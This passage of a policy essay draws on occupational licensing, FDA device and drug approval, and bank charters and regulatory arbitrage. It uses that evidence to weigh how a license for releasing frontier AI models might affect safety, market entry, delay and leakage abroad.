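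Regulation can improve safety even when self-interest helps produce it. Midwifery licenses saved lives, although they came partly from a campaign against midwives led by doctors, who competed with them for patients. Some of the doctors wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. The campaign was partly unfair, since studies at the time found that mothers attended by trained midwives died less often than mothers attended by doctors.

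### Why stricter licenses seldom improve quality

Most research on modern licensing is less encouraging. In 2015 the White House reviewed twelve studies of quality and safety, and only two linked stricter licensing to better quality (*Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?*, The Regulatory Review, 2015). Anderson and colleagues summarize research on dentists, which found that Air Force recruits who grew up in states with strict requirements for dentists had no healthier teeth than recruits from other states, although basic dental services cost more under stricter rules.

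Anderson and colleagues note that modern studies usually measure the effect of a small change to a system that already licenses many kinds of practitioner, while the midwifery laws introduced licenses where there had been none. This distinction helps but does not explain every case. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, cites a government study of states that began licensing electricians between 1992 and 2007. The study found no clear effect on electricians' own deaths and injuries.

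In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues examined whether customers care about licenses, using more than a million requests for home services such as painting and renovation on an online platform. Customers posted a job and received bids that showed the price, past reviews and, in some cases, a badge confirming a license. Professionals uploaded proof of their licenses, which the platform typically took about six days to check before displaying the badge. The length of the wait was effectively random, so any jump in hiring when the badge appeared would have been due to the badge.

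There was no detectable jump in hiring, although a professional's first review did make customers more likely to hire them. In a separate national survey of people who had recently bought home services, fewer than 1 percent named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing a provider. Only 61 percent were sure their provider had a license, and most of those found out when they signed the contract.

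Farronato and colleagues also compared states with looser and stricter requirements. Customers in stricter states received fewer bids and paid higher prices, but they gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again. The version published in 2024 adds some evidence that customers treat reviews and licenses as substitutes. The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that opposes many licenses, reached a similar result by comparing six kinds of service provider on either side of state borders.

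The classic argument for minimum standards is that buyers cannot recognize quality, but reviews weaken that argument. Businesses can try AI models before buying them and read published test scores, so a license would probably tell them little about ordinary performance. Reviews are a poor guide to danger, however. Farronato and colleagues warn that their measures could miss very rare accidents, faults that customers cannot see and harm to people other than the customer, which are the main reasons to license frontier AI. Their finding is a good argument against licensing models to protect customers from bad answers, but it has almost no bearing on licensing them to prevent catastrophic misuse.

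### Moving between states

A nurse or electrician who moves to another state often has to qualify again, which may mean more training, another exam and another fee. Furman reported that workers in the most heavily licensed occupations were much less likely than other workers to move between states, but almost as likely to move within their own state. This suggests that licensing, more than a general reluctance to move, keeps these workers from changing states. The Knee Regulatory Research Center (2024), at West Virginia University, estimates that licensing reduces movement between states by up to 7 percent.

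Military spouses relocate when the armed forces transfer their partners, so their moves do not depend on where jobs are plentiful. Kihwan Bae, an economist at the Knee Center, studied 45 states as they introduced faster licensing for these spouses between 2011 and 2019. The employment rate of spouses who had just moved between states rose by 7.8 percentage points, about 17 percent above its earlier level, according to a summary that the Archbridge Institute published in 2026. Much of the harm from relicensing therefore comes from waiting. Delay can likewise matter more than compliance costs to a company seeking approval for an AI model.

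About half the states have gone further and adopted universal recognition, under which a state accepts licenses from any other state. Studies differ on whether this increases migration. An early study by Bae and Edward Timmons, which the Archbridge Institute also published, found that migration rose by nearly 50 percent. It covered 21 occupations, and according to the Cato Institute's summary, employment among people in them rose by 0.98 percentage points. Jain (2026), a Princeton thesis on 24 states, found a 0.8 percent rise in employment and slightly more commuting across state borders, but no significant change in migration. Kleiner and Soltas assume that about 1.5 percent of workers move between states each year, so even a 50 percent increase would add less than 1 percent of workers.

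State recognition of outside licenses affected doctors' services much more than where they lived. Oh and Kleiner (2025), in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, found that the share of people with a personal doctor rose by 6 percentage points after states recognized outside licenses. Doctors did not move in greater numbers but treated patients across state lines, through temporary work and video or telephone appointments, according to NBER's *Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition and Healthcare Access* (2025). Patients' use of healthcare did not rise significantly in states that recognized outside licenses only for people who became residents.

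This is the closest occupational parallel to AI, because a lab can also serve distant customers without moving. If countries accepted one another's approvals, labs could more easily sell abroad from where they are. Without recognition, a lab pays the fixed compliance cost again in each country. In the earlier invented example, an entrant expected to gain $50 million without a license, so five separate approvals at $10 million each would use up that gain even if they caused no delay. A country that recognized foreign approvals only for labs with local offices could expect the same disappointing result as the states with residency requirements.

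Licensing can also push practitioners out of a state. Anderson and colleagues recount that Illinois began licensing medical practitioners in 1877, and that a year later its Board of Health estimated the law had driven at least 1,400 people without medical degrees from the state. The board had an interest in reporting results, and its estimate does not show where those people went. If they resumed practice in a neighboring state, Illinois patients became safer partly because the risk moved to patients elsewhere, the same leakage that critics of AI licensing predict.

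### Boards run by insiders, and exemptions for existing workers

According to the Mackinac Center, Michigan's constitution requires license holders to control the boards that set the requirements for their own occupations. Board members know the work well, but they earn more when fewer people qualify. Professional associations in Michigan have asked for licenses for hunting guides and music therapists. Realtors helped defeat a bill that would have let people manage other owners' property without a real estate license.

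Grandfather clauses, which exempt people who already do the job, explain much of why workers ask for licensing despite the costs to workers that Kleiner and Soltas estimate. Existing workers get the higher wages without paying for the training, and later entrants bear the cost. In 2021, Michigan legislators proposed bringing back the license for dietitians and nutritionists, which the state had repealed for lack of a clear safety benefit. Many people already in those jobs would have received the license automatically. Some midwifery laws also exempted experienced midwives, which avoided a sudden shortage but left untrained people attending births.

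An AI regulator would face the same problem with expertise. It would probably rely on current or former lab employees to write its tests, and those tests might suit the methods of the labs where they had worked. Including academics, security specialists and smaller developers among the test writers would reduce the labs' influence.

Some states try to limit self-interested licensing by reviewing proposals before the legislature votes. In these "sunrise" reviews, officials ask whether the public faces a real danger that a milder rule could not prevent. According to an analysis cited by the Mackinac Center, officials declined to recommend a license in 80 percent of nearly 500 reviews. Maine has used such reviews since 1995, and Furman reported that only one occupation had gained a license there in 15 years. A legislature could ask for a similar review before adding a requirement to an AI license,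 especially if the leading labs had proposed the requirement.

Exempting existing AI models from licensing would probably do less lasting damage than exempting existing workers, because a leading model can become outdated within a year, while a worker may use an automatically granted license for thirty. The advantage would last much longer if the exemption applied to the company and therefore to its later models.

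## Approval of medical devices and drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve many medical products before they go on sale, so its approval process is the closest long-running equivalent of a license to release an AI model. The FDA has also moved many products from stricter rules to looser ones, and economists have used those changes to estimate the costs of advance approval and test whether it improves safety.

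A company with a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, and then needs the FDA's permission to try it on people. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) describes the usual sequence of trials. In Phase I, researchers check for side effects in 20 to 80 people. In Phase II, they test up to a few hundred people for evidence that the drug works. Phase III trials, with hundreds to 3,000 people, must confirm the findings of both earlier phases. The company then submits the evidence to the FDA, along with details of how it will make and label the drug. Specialists review the application, often ask for more information, and decide whether to approve the drug.

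Congress gave the FDA control over medical devices in 1976, after several well-publicized failures. The agency sorts devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, usually only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, usually have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III covers high-risk devices such as pacemakers and usually requires clinical evidence. A markedly new device also starts in Class III, because nobody knows its risks yet.

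*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of the FDA's requirements at $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. Class II review also delayed sales by ten months on average. The companies estimated their own costs, so the figures may be high.

### What happened under lighter rules

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied device types that the FDA moved to a lower class. The agency moved twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. It moved a larger group from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. Rogers compared each type with similar types that kept their class. The comparison is fair only if companies could not plan around the change. They probably could not, since the FDA took about ten years to announce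 its decision on contact lenses. Innovation in the reclassified types and the comparison types also followed similar trends in the decade before the moves.

The table gives Rogers's preferred estimates. Each entry lists the yearly average for a device type before the move, then the change relative to similar types.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3, up 11.6 | 16.5, up 10.4 (possibly chance) |
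| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95, up 3.0 | No data, since makers no longer submit them |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9, up 6.4 | 7.5, up 5.4 |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down about 27 percent |
| Hospitalizations reported | 0.25, up 3.0 | 0.14, down 1.8 |

Moving a type of device from Class III to Class II greatly increased entry. Before the move, the FDA received a submission for a device of that type from a company new to the agency about once every fourteen years, and afterward about once every two years. Submissions from the least experienced quarter of firms rose by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced. Rogers checked whether the new entrants were subsidiaries of established companies, and found that only one of 20 new makers of spinal implants was.

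An AI license would probably affect entry less than device approval does. FDA requirements account for about $75 million, or four-fifths, of the $94 million it costs to bring a Class III device to market. If a developer spent $250 million on training and another $75 million on approval, approval would be less than a quarter of the combined cost. Many device inventors are also practicing doctors who can design a better product without much money, but few people outside a large lab can do the same with a frontier model.

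The price result is less certain. Rogers reports that prices fell 32 percent for devices moved to Class I, but this treats a logarithmic estimate as a percentage, and the exact conversion is about 27 percent. Rogers used a language model to match devices to medical procedures, and when professional medical coders did the matching, the estimated fall was about 13 percent. For devices moved from Class III to Class II, prices barely changed under either matching method, even though many more firms entered.

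Matthew Fiedler, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, assessed an earlier version of the study in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. Fiedler accepted that a device's class has a big effect on patents and entry, but noted that prices changed little after moves to Class II and called the safety results for those moves mixed and somewhat noisy. Fiedler also doubted that the results would apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose unusual ones to move.

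Fiedler's most serious objection is to the finding that injuries fell sharply after devices moved to Class I. The FDA's database of injury reports began to include reports from manufacturers in 1996, just as many devices changed class. The table gives a fall of 1.8 hospitalizations a year, relative to comparison devices, for devices that had averaged only 0.14. That is possible only if reports about the comparison devices rose sharply at the same time.

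The 2025 version includes several checks. Reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell, as did serious injuries per procedure in the 15 device types that Rogers could match to insurance claims. From about seven years after the change, the recall rate was about half that of the comparison devices. These checks make it unlikely that moving to Class I made devices more dangerous, although the size of any improvement is uncertain.

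Moving a device from Class III to Class II is the closer parallel to relaxing an AI license, and the evidence on safety is worse for these moves. Reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year. This may be because more people were using the devices, but Rogers could match too few devices to procedures to find out.

### Lawsuits in place of advance review

Rogers attributes the better safety record of Class I devices to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, courts often held that FDA clearance of a Class II device protected its maker from injury claims under state law. Makers of Class I devices had no such protection. Moving a device to Class I therefore removed the review but exposed the maker to lawsuits, and that exposure may have encouraged more care than the review had.

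Two findings support this account. First, large firms became over 150 percent more likely to file patents that mentioned safety, while small firms responded less. Small firms have less to lose because they can go bankrupt when damages exceed their assets. Second, after the FDA moved more than 200 further device types to Class I in 2015, injuries did not change detectably, and the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. Court decisions had already exposed most of these device types to lawsuits, so for them the change removed only the review. The review therefore seems to have added little safety for well-understood products of modest risk.

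The effect of moving a device type to a lower class also depended on its age. As engineers learn how a device fails, they can write technical standards that prevent the known faults. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to Class II no longer raises the share of serious injuries once a device type has been in use for about 30 years, and that the threshold for a move from Class II to Class I is 63 years. These thresholds are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to varied cases. In one alternative test, the effect of age on moves to Class I was too small to distinguish from chance. More than 80 percent of Class III device types are already over 30 years old.

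Frontier models fail both of Rogers's conditions. Companies have sold general-purpose models for only a few years, and each new one can have abilities its developers did not predict. The threat of damages also weakens when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, as *Certified Safe* argued and as the behavior of small device makers suggests. Rogers proposes requiring small firms to buy insurance, so that insurers would set safety conditions, but an insurer covering catastrophic misuse of AI would have few past claims on which to base its prices.

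Requiring tests before sale may help the market for new, high-risk devices, because doctors hesitate to implant a device that nobody has tested. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) used differences between American and European device rules to estimate the value of this testing. They found that without information from required tests, the risk would shut down the market. American requirements were close to the best level in their model, and more testing could have raised the economic benefit in Europe by up to about 20 percent. An AI license would do less to build demand, because customers can try a model themselves.

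Europe has since tightened its device rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, until recently the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' self-reports. A 2026 economic model now supports the claim. It shows that a longer review leaves less patent protection, because the patent term starts at filing, and estimates that three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort by about 13 percent.

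### Who waits longest

A regulator may also be slow because it has not yet decided how to judge a product. Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 34 percent longer in review than the first follower, a difference of 7.2 months. The delay cost at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a device to market. In the entry formula used earlier, this delay would increase T only for the pioneer.

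The delay seems to have arisen because neither the FDA nor the applicant knew what an application should contain, rather than because the technology was unfamiliar. Stern looked at heart devices that the FDA had put in a new category because of a design change, such as later implantable defibrillators with two electrodes, although it already knew the underlying technology. The first device in a new category still waited five to seven months longer, while being the first to use a technology made no detectable difference.

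After the FDA published guidance for nine categories of heart device, approval took about six months (41 percent) less than for comparable devices without guidance. Some of the reduction may have had other causes, because the FDA chose which categories to cover, but Stern's comparison matched the devices on their earlier approval times.

Small firms seem to have avoided going first. Firms with limited finances accounted for 7 to 17 percent of pioneers and 14 to 23 percent of followers, depending on how limited finances are defined. The gap is only weakly statistically significant. Stern's data omit devices that never won approval, so they cannot show how many small firms gave up.

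Drugs show the opposite pattern. In Stern's data, review took about 2 percent longer for each successive entrant. University of Texas at Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020) describes a study by Francisco Polidoro of 291 drugs approved over 35 years. More than half of new drugs took over 20 months to be approved when the FDA had more information about existing treatments for the same condition, compared with 20 percent when it had less.

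Nearly every drug goes through similar trials, so companies know what the FDA expects, and the first drug for a disease does not need a new procedure. Patients also press hardest for a first treatment. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) note in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* that political pressure over AIDS drugs eased after the FDA approved the first one, AZT, in 1987, and that later AIDS drugs took longer to approve.

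An AI regulator would probably start out like the device reviewers. A seven-month delay would use up most of a technical lead that lasts less than a year, and it would fall on the lab with the first model of a new kind, often an incumbent. Followers would gain if the regulator published what it had learned, but if the requirements stayed private, the leading lab would keep an advantage over newcomers.

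The benefit to followers may also affect expert advice. Stern examined votes by FDA advisory committee members at 110 meetings. Members with financial ties to industry were 18 percent more likely than others to support a new device, mainly because they supported products from competitors of the companies they had ties with. Stern suggests they may have been clearing a path for later products, although the evidence for that motive is preliminary. An AI regulator that relied on experts with ties to the labs should therefore watch for both leniency and hostility toward those labs' rivals.

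### Deadlines and large firms

Large drug companies used to get faster decisions. Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, studied drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 and found shorter reviews for firms that spent more on research and were less diversified. Larger and more experienced firms also moved faster, according to Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*

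Carpenter and colleagues traced much of large firms' advantage, which resembles regulatory capture, to reviewers' familiarity with the companies. They examined 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including drugs that the FDA had not approved, and gathered data on companies' lobbying budgets. Familiarity accounted for 30 to 55 percent of the advantage. A reviewer who has seen ten applications from a company has less to find out about the eleventh, even if the company's safety record is slightly below average. Together, familiarity and the benefit of being early to treat a disease accounted for as much as 70 percent. They found no consistent evidence that political influence mattered.

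In 1992, Congress required drug companies to pay a fee with each application, about $100,000 in 1993 and $310,000 by 2001. In return, the FDA promised to review the most important new drugs within six months and others within twelve. The fees would expire after five years unless Congress renewed them, so the agency had a strong reason to keep its promise. The average review time fell from about 30 months before the reform to less than 12 months six years later. Berndt, Gottschalk and Philipson attribute about two-thirds of the decline between 1991 and 2002 to the fee laws.

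The large-firm advantage then mostly disappeared. *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms* (Olson, 2000) compared drugs approved before and after the change, up to 1995, and found that reviewers had become less responsive to differences among companies. But the study covered only approved drugs, and Carpenter and colleagues found that leaving out unapproved drugs understates the advantage of large firms.

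More money alone does not explain why FDA reviews became faster after 1992. Congress had increased the agency's budget several times before then with little effect on speed, and the agency seldom met a 180-day target set in 1962, which carried no penalty. A deadline with consequences might therefore protect entrants to the AI market better than a subsidy would. However, an agency that depends on fees from the companies it regulates may become too eager to please them.

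### The dispute over the 1962 drug law

American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. A company could begin selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a limited time. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

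Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster in 1962 with amendments that required companies to prove a drug's effectiveness in well-controlled trials and the FDA to approve it before sale. These changes did not closely match the disaster, since the existing safety rule had already kept thalidomide from being approved. But the old system had depended on one reviewer objecting in time, and the company had still given the drug to American patients through doctors who were supposedly testing it.

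The number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year afterward. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that it would have stayed near 40 without the new law, and he found little evidence that the drugs introduced afterward were more effective. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs.

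Critics noted that the number of new drugs had been falling for several years before 1962. Research became less productive in Britain too, although a 1978 comparison by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found a steeper fall in the United States, which suggests that the law caused part of the decline. Peltzman also counted the absence of useless drugs as a loss. When the FDA reviewed products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 ineffective.

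The dispute also concerns delay. Dranove and Meltzer (1994) found in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?* that the average time from a drug's first patent application to FDA approval had risen from 3.5 to 13.5 years since the amendments. More important drugs reached approval faster, so the average delay overstates the harm to patients. Carpenter and colleagues cite research finding that the amendments reduced productivity most at small firms.

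In the 1970s and 1980s, many companies launched drugs abroad before gaining American approval, so American patients often waited for drugs that people elsewhere were already using (Olson 2009, *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches*). Only 2 to 3 percent of new drugs appeared first in the United States in the early 1980s, but more than 60 percent did by 1998, after the fee reform. Slow approval had changed the order in which countries got new drugs without driving companies out of the American market, and faster reviews reversed that order. Slow licensing of AI models could likewise mean that American users get new models later than people elsewhere, even if no lab moved.

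### Who runs the trials, and where

The 1962 requirement for controlled trials created a lot of specialized work. Companies had to recruit patients, monitor hospitals, analyze results and keep records that an inspector could check. Many hired outside firms, which became known as contract research organizations. Dennis Gillings, a statistician in North Carolina, founded Quintiles in 1982. Parexel, which opened in Massachusetts the same year, began by helping foreign companies get through the FDA's process. Quintiles is now part of IQVIA, which employs more than 80,000 people worldwide. Drug companies also used contractors to cut costs, so approval rules explain only part of this growth.

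Outside testing did not guarantee honest results. In the 1970s federal investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large American contractor that tested chemicals and drugs on animals, had fabricated results. A jury convicted three of its former officials in 1983. The FDA responded to this and other poor laboratory work with detailed standards for running studies and keeping records. American rules now make a contractor legally responsible for any trial duties that a drug company transfers to it in writing. Like drug contractors, outside testers of AI models would have a reason to please the labs that pay them, and an AI regulator could impose similar duties.

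The FDA accepts foreign trials that meet its standards, so a company can test a drug abroad and sell it in the United States. In 2010 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 80 percent of the drug applications approved in 2008 included foreign data, and that the FDA had inspected 0.7 percent of the foreign trial sites, compared with 1.9 percent of the American ones.

The rules for starting a drug trial depend on where the trial takes place, and countries compete over them. In the United States, a company must submit a detailed file and wait 30 days before it first gives a drug to people. Under a route that Australia introduced in 1991, an ethics committee reviews the trial and the company then notifies the national regulator, which does not usually assess the data. Australia has become popular for Phase I trials, including those run by American start-ups. It also refunds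 a large share of small companies' research spending, so the simpler procedure is not the only attraction.

China reached a similar result by a different method. In 2015 its regulator had a backlog of about 22,000 drug applications, and companies often waited a year or more to begin a trial. The government hired more reviewers and ordered companies to check their trial data for fraud. The companies then withdrew most of the applications involved. Since 2018 a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator does not object within 60 working days, and in 2025 China cut the period to 30 for some innovative drugs. By several counts, more new trials were starting in China each year than in the United States by the mid-2020s. Lower costs, a large patient population and heavy investment in biotechnology also contributed.

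These moves took early testing and its skilled jobs out of the United States without ending American control over sales. Similarly, AI developers could probably avoid an American training license by training models abroad, but they would still need a release license to sell those models in the United States. If an American AI regulator accepted safety tests from abroad, some of the safety work could move too, and the regulator would need enough inspectors to check it there.

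## Bank charters, capital rules and trading moved abroad

An American bank needs a license, called a charter, from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. Before taking insured deposits, it also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which reviews the bank's business plan and its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Economists have studied how charters affect entry. Finance also provides good evidence on how firms escape a rule, because banks can move contracts and loans abroad far more easily than a drug company can move a trial.

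### Why so few new banks opened after 2009

Investors founded an average of more than 130 American banks a year between 1976 and 2009, but only four in total between 2010 and 2015. Many people blamed the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, for instance, the FDIC began holding new banks to their original business plans for seven years instead of three. But the crisis also left weak demand for loans and interest rates near zero. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tried to separate these causes.

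Low rates hurt new banks more than old ones. An established bank still earns interest on loans it made when rates were higher, while a new bank has no old loans. New banks also keep about 22 percent of their assets in short-term lending to other banks, compared with less than 4 percent at small established banks. Established banks, which were not subject to the seven-year rule, also opened far fewer branches in new areas after the crisis, another sign that the economy mattered.

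Adams and Gramlich used county records from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how the number of new banks depended on interest rates, local population and income, and changes in banking law. Their model predicts 136 new banks for 2006, the last year before the crisis. They then gave the model 2013 economic conditions but left out the change that began in 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law after the crisis. The prediction fell to 34, so about 75 percent of the decline would have happened without new regulation.

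When Adams and Gramlich kept the healthy economy of 2006 and added only the change of 2010, the predicted number of new banks fell to nine, a drop of 94 percent. The percentages overlap because either cause alone would have deterred most founders, so regulation cannot simply be credited with the other 25 percent. The estimated change of 2010 also includes anything else that happened around then, such as investors' new fear of risk. Regulation alone could therefore explain anywhere from none of the decline to more than 90 percent of it.

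The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent in July 2023. Small banks' income rose, but still few new banks opened. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, therefore looked for longer-term causes in data from 1960 to 2023 and concluded that technology did the most to reduce the number of new banks. A large bank can now serve a distant town through a phone app and spread the cost of the software over millions of customers.

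In their model, easing both regulation and opening capital requirements by a typical amount would add 13 new banks a year under 2023 conditions, although their conclusion puts the gain at five or six. Both figures are far below the average of 185 a year between 1960 and 2006. Their evidence on the effect of technology is weaker than it looks. They measure technology by total American investment in computers and software, which has grown for decades, so any other obstacle that grew steadily would produce a similar result. If their account is right, loosening a license does little for entry once established firms have large advantages of scale, as they do in frontier AI.

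OCC records show how applicants reacted to the regulators. The figures in the table come from the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) and leave out state charters.

| Period | Applications for new charters | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 138 | 116 |
| 2006 | 57 | 47 |
| 2009 | 22 | 13 |
| 2012 to 2015, all four years | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to August 5 | 22 | 14 |

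Between 2012 and 2015 the OCC rejected almost no applicants for bank charters because almost nobody applied. An AI regulator could likewise refuse few applicants while many possible entrants never applied.

Applications jumped in 2025, after a new administration appointed friendlier regulators. Interest rates were lower that year than in late 2023, so they cannot explain the increase. But according to Banking Dive, most of the 18 applications were for trust charters, which let a company hold customers' assets but not take deposits or lend. A 2025 law on stablecoins (digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem for dollars) also gave cryptocurrency firms a new reason to apply.

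Openings of ordinary banks have recovered less. Four community banks opened in the first half of 2026, compared with three in all of 2025 (Seay and Mangulabnan, 2026). By mid-September, Reosti (2026), in *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*, counted seven new institutions. That is less than 0.2 percent of the country's 4,238 insured banks (FDIC, 2026). Before the crisis, new banks reached about 2.5 percent of the total at the peak of each business cycle.

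Regulators are now trying to make it cheaper to start a bank. The usual minimum capital for a new bank doubled after the crisis, from about $10 million to $20 million, but since the start of 2025 the FDIC has accepted $15 million from one applicant and $19 million from another. *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency promised qualified applicants a conditional approval within 120 days, followed by a year to organize the bank. This lets founders find out whether they are likely to get a charter before they spend most of their money, much like an AI developer that gets permission before training. Easier entry also carries a risk, because new banks are more likely to fail in their early years.

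### Three ways to leave a regulator's reach

A firm that dislikes a rule can move its staff or change its legal booking, meaning the company and country in which it records a contract. Customers can switch to a supplier the rule does not cover, or lose the service when a supplier withdraws.

Booking is usually the cheapest to move, since it may take only a signature. The same people then take the same risks under a different regulator, or under none. Moving staff costs more and takes away skills that the first country's regulator could have drawn on. When customers move, the public may be at risk even if the licensed firms are safe.

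### Lending that crossed borders

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) provide the broadest evidence on movement abroad in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*. They examined lending by banks from 26 countries to borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries, they measured the yearly percentage change in what borrowers in one owed to banks from the other. They compared this with surveys of both countries' banking rules, allowing for differences in wealth, growth prospects and legal systems.

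Houston and colleagues found that cross-border bank lending grew faster when the bank's home country had stricter rules and the borrower's country had looser ones. This was true of capital requirements, limits on what banks may do, and the powers of the regulator. Lending between a typical pair of countries grew by 2.9 percent a year, though this varied widely, and the total owed to international banks reached $34 trillion in 2007. Governments may change their rules in response to lending, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. The pattern held when Houston and colleagues tested for this in several ways, including by comparing changes in rules with changes in lending.

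Their lending data classify a bank by its nationality, wherever its office is. If an American bank's London office lends to a British bank, the loan counts as American lending to Britain. The data therefore show where the money went but not where the bankers worked. In a separate analysis of 301 large banks, Houston and colleagues found that banks from stricter countries were more likely to have a branch or subsidiary in countries with lighter rules. Opening those offices would move at least some staff.

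Loose banking rules attracted much more lending in countries with advanced economies, secure property rights and strong protection for lenders. A country is therefore unlikely to attract many AI labs just by not requiring a license. Labs would also need reliable electricity, courts that enforce contracts and enough skilled engineers.

Movement from strict countries to lax ones can spread good practice, although Houston and colleagues worry that countries will compete to have the weakest rules. Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, describes research with Andrew Karolyi on banks that bought banks abroad. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than those governing the banks they bought, and investors reacted better to a deal when the buyer's home rules were strict. Karolyi concludes that some forms of regulatory arbitrage, or arranging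 business to escape stricter rules, may be harmless. A strictly supervised buyer may bring better controls with it. But share prices only reflect what investors expect to gain, and taxpayers who might have to rescue the bank could see the deal differently.

### A third of the British cut leaked away

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) estimates leakage within Britain. The country's financial regulator, then the Financial Services Authority, used to set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 percent of its risk-adjusted assets. A higher minimum makes lending more expensive for a bank, because capital from shareholders usually costs more than borrowed money.

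These minimums applied to British banks and to the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, which are separate companies under British law. A branch of a foreign bank is legally part of its parent, so the parent's home regulator set its requirement, typically 8 percent. Of the 277 banks in the study, 173 were branches. Two banks lending to the same company in London could therefore face very different capital requirements.

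Aiyar and colleagues studied bank lending between 1998 and 2007. The regulator set each bank's minimum capital requirement mostly on the basis of its organization, systems and reporting, so a higher requirement was seldom a reaction to the bank's recent lending. They also allowed for changes in demand by tracking employment in the industries each bank lent to. Banks cut lending when their own requirement rose, and foreign branches lent more when the requirement rose for competing banks. This extra lending replaced about one-third of the cut.

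Lending leaked because customers moved, so neither bank had to move its staff or its booking. Counting only leakage through branches, the rule kept about two-thirds of its effect on total lending. Borrowers could also have sold bonds or borrowed directly from abroad, so the total leakage may have been higher.

Leakage from an AI license could be larger, because a business can switch to a foreign AI model of similar quality within days. Business borrowers often need a lender that knows their local market, and switching lenders takes time. The one-third figure would be a poor guide if foreign models were much weaker than domestic ones, because it comes from a market where the unlicensed suppliers were already present and offered nearly the same product.

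International bank regulators have since agreed on a partial remedy. Under the Basel III rules, when a country raises a particular capital requirement during a lending boom, other countries' regulators apply it to their own banks' lending there, up to a limit. The requirement then works more like a market-access rule, since it depends on where the borrower is. The remedy also requires regulators to cooperate, which may be difficult between countries that compete over AI.

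### How American swaps became foreign on paper

A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for one that follows the market. Swaps helped ruin the American insurer AIG in 2008. Its London unit had used them to sell protection against losses on mortgage investments, with the parent company's guarantee, and the US government had to rescue the whole group. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required dealers to report their swaps, trade many on open platforms and pass many through clearing houses, which collect deposits to cover losses if one side fails to pay.

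The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had to decide how far these rules reached abroad. One of its lawyers said in 2010 that the act covered American banks' trading worldwide, according to Finadium's *Derivatives trades have moved from the US to Europe*. After heavy lobbying by the banks, the agency issued narrower guidance in 2013. It applied more of the rules to foreign branches, and to foreign affiliates whose American parents guaranteed their swaps, than to foreign affiliates without a guarantee.

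Suppose that an American bank's London affiliate regularly traded swaps with a German bank. The American bank could take these trades out of most CFTC rules in a few steps:

1. It asked the German bank to sign a change to the contract that governed all their swaps. The change removed the parent's guarantee and allowed trades to move between the bank's companies.
2. It recorded new swaps with the German bank in the London affiliate, which no longer had a guarantee.
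3. If a trader in New York had negotiated the swap, the bank assigned it to the London affiliate afterward.
4. The affiliate then followed British and European rules on reporting, clearing and trading platforms.

Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* reports that one large bank removed the guarantees between its London affiliate and about 20 foreign dealers. GlobalCapital's *London-based affiliates seek to maintain parent entity guarantees* reports that some trading partners objected. Without the guarantee, they could not claim against the American parent if the affiliate failed.

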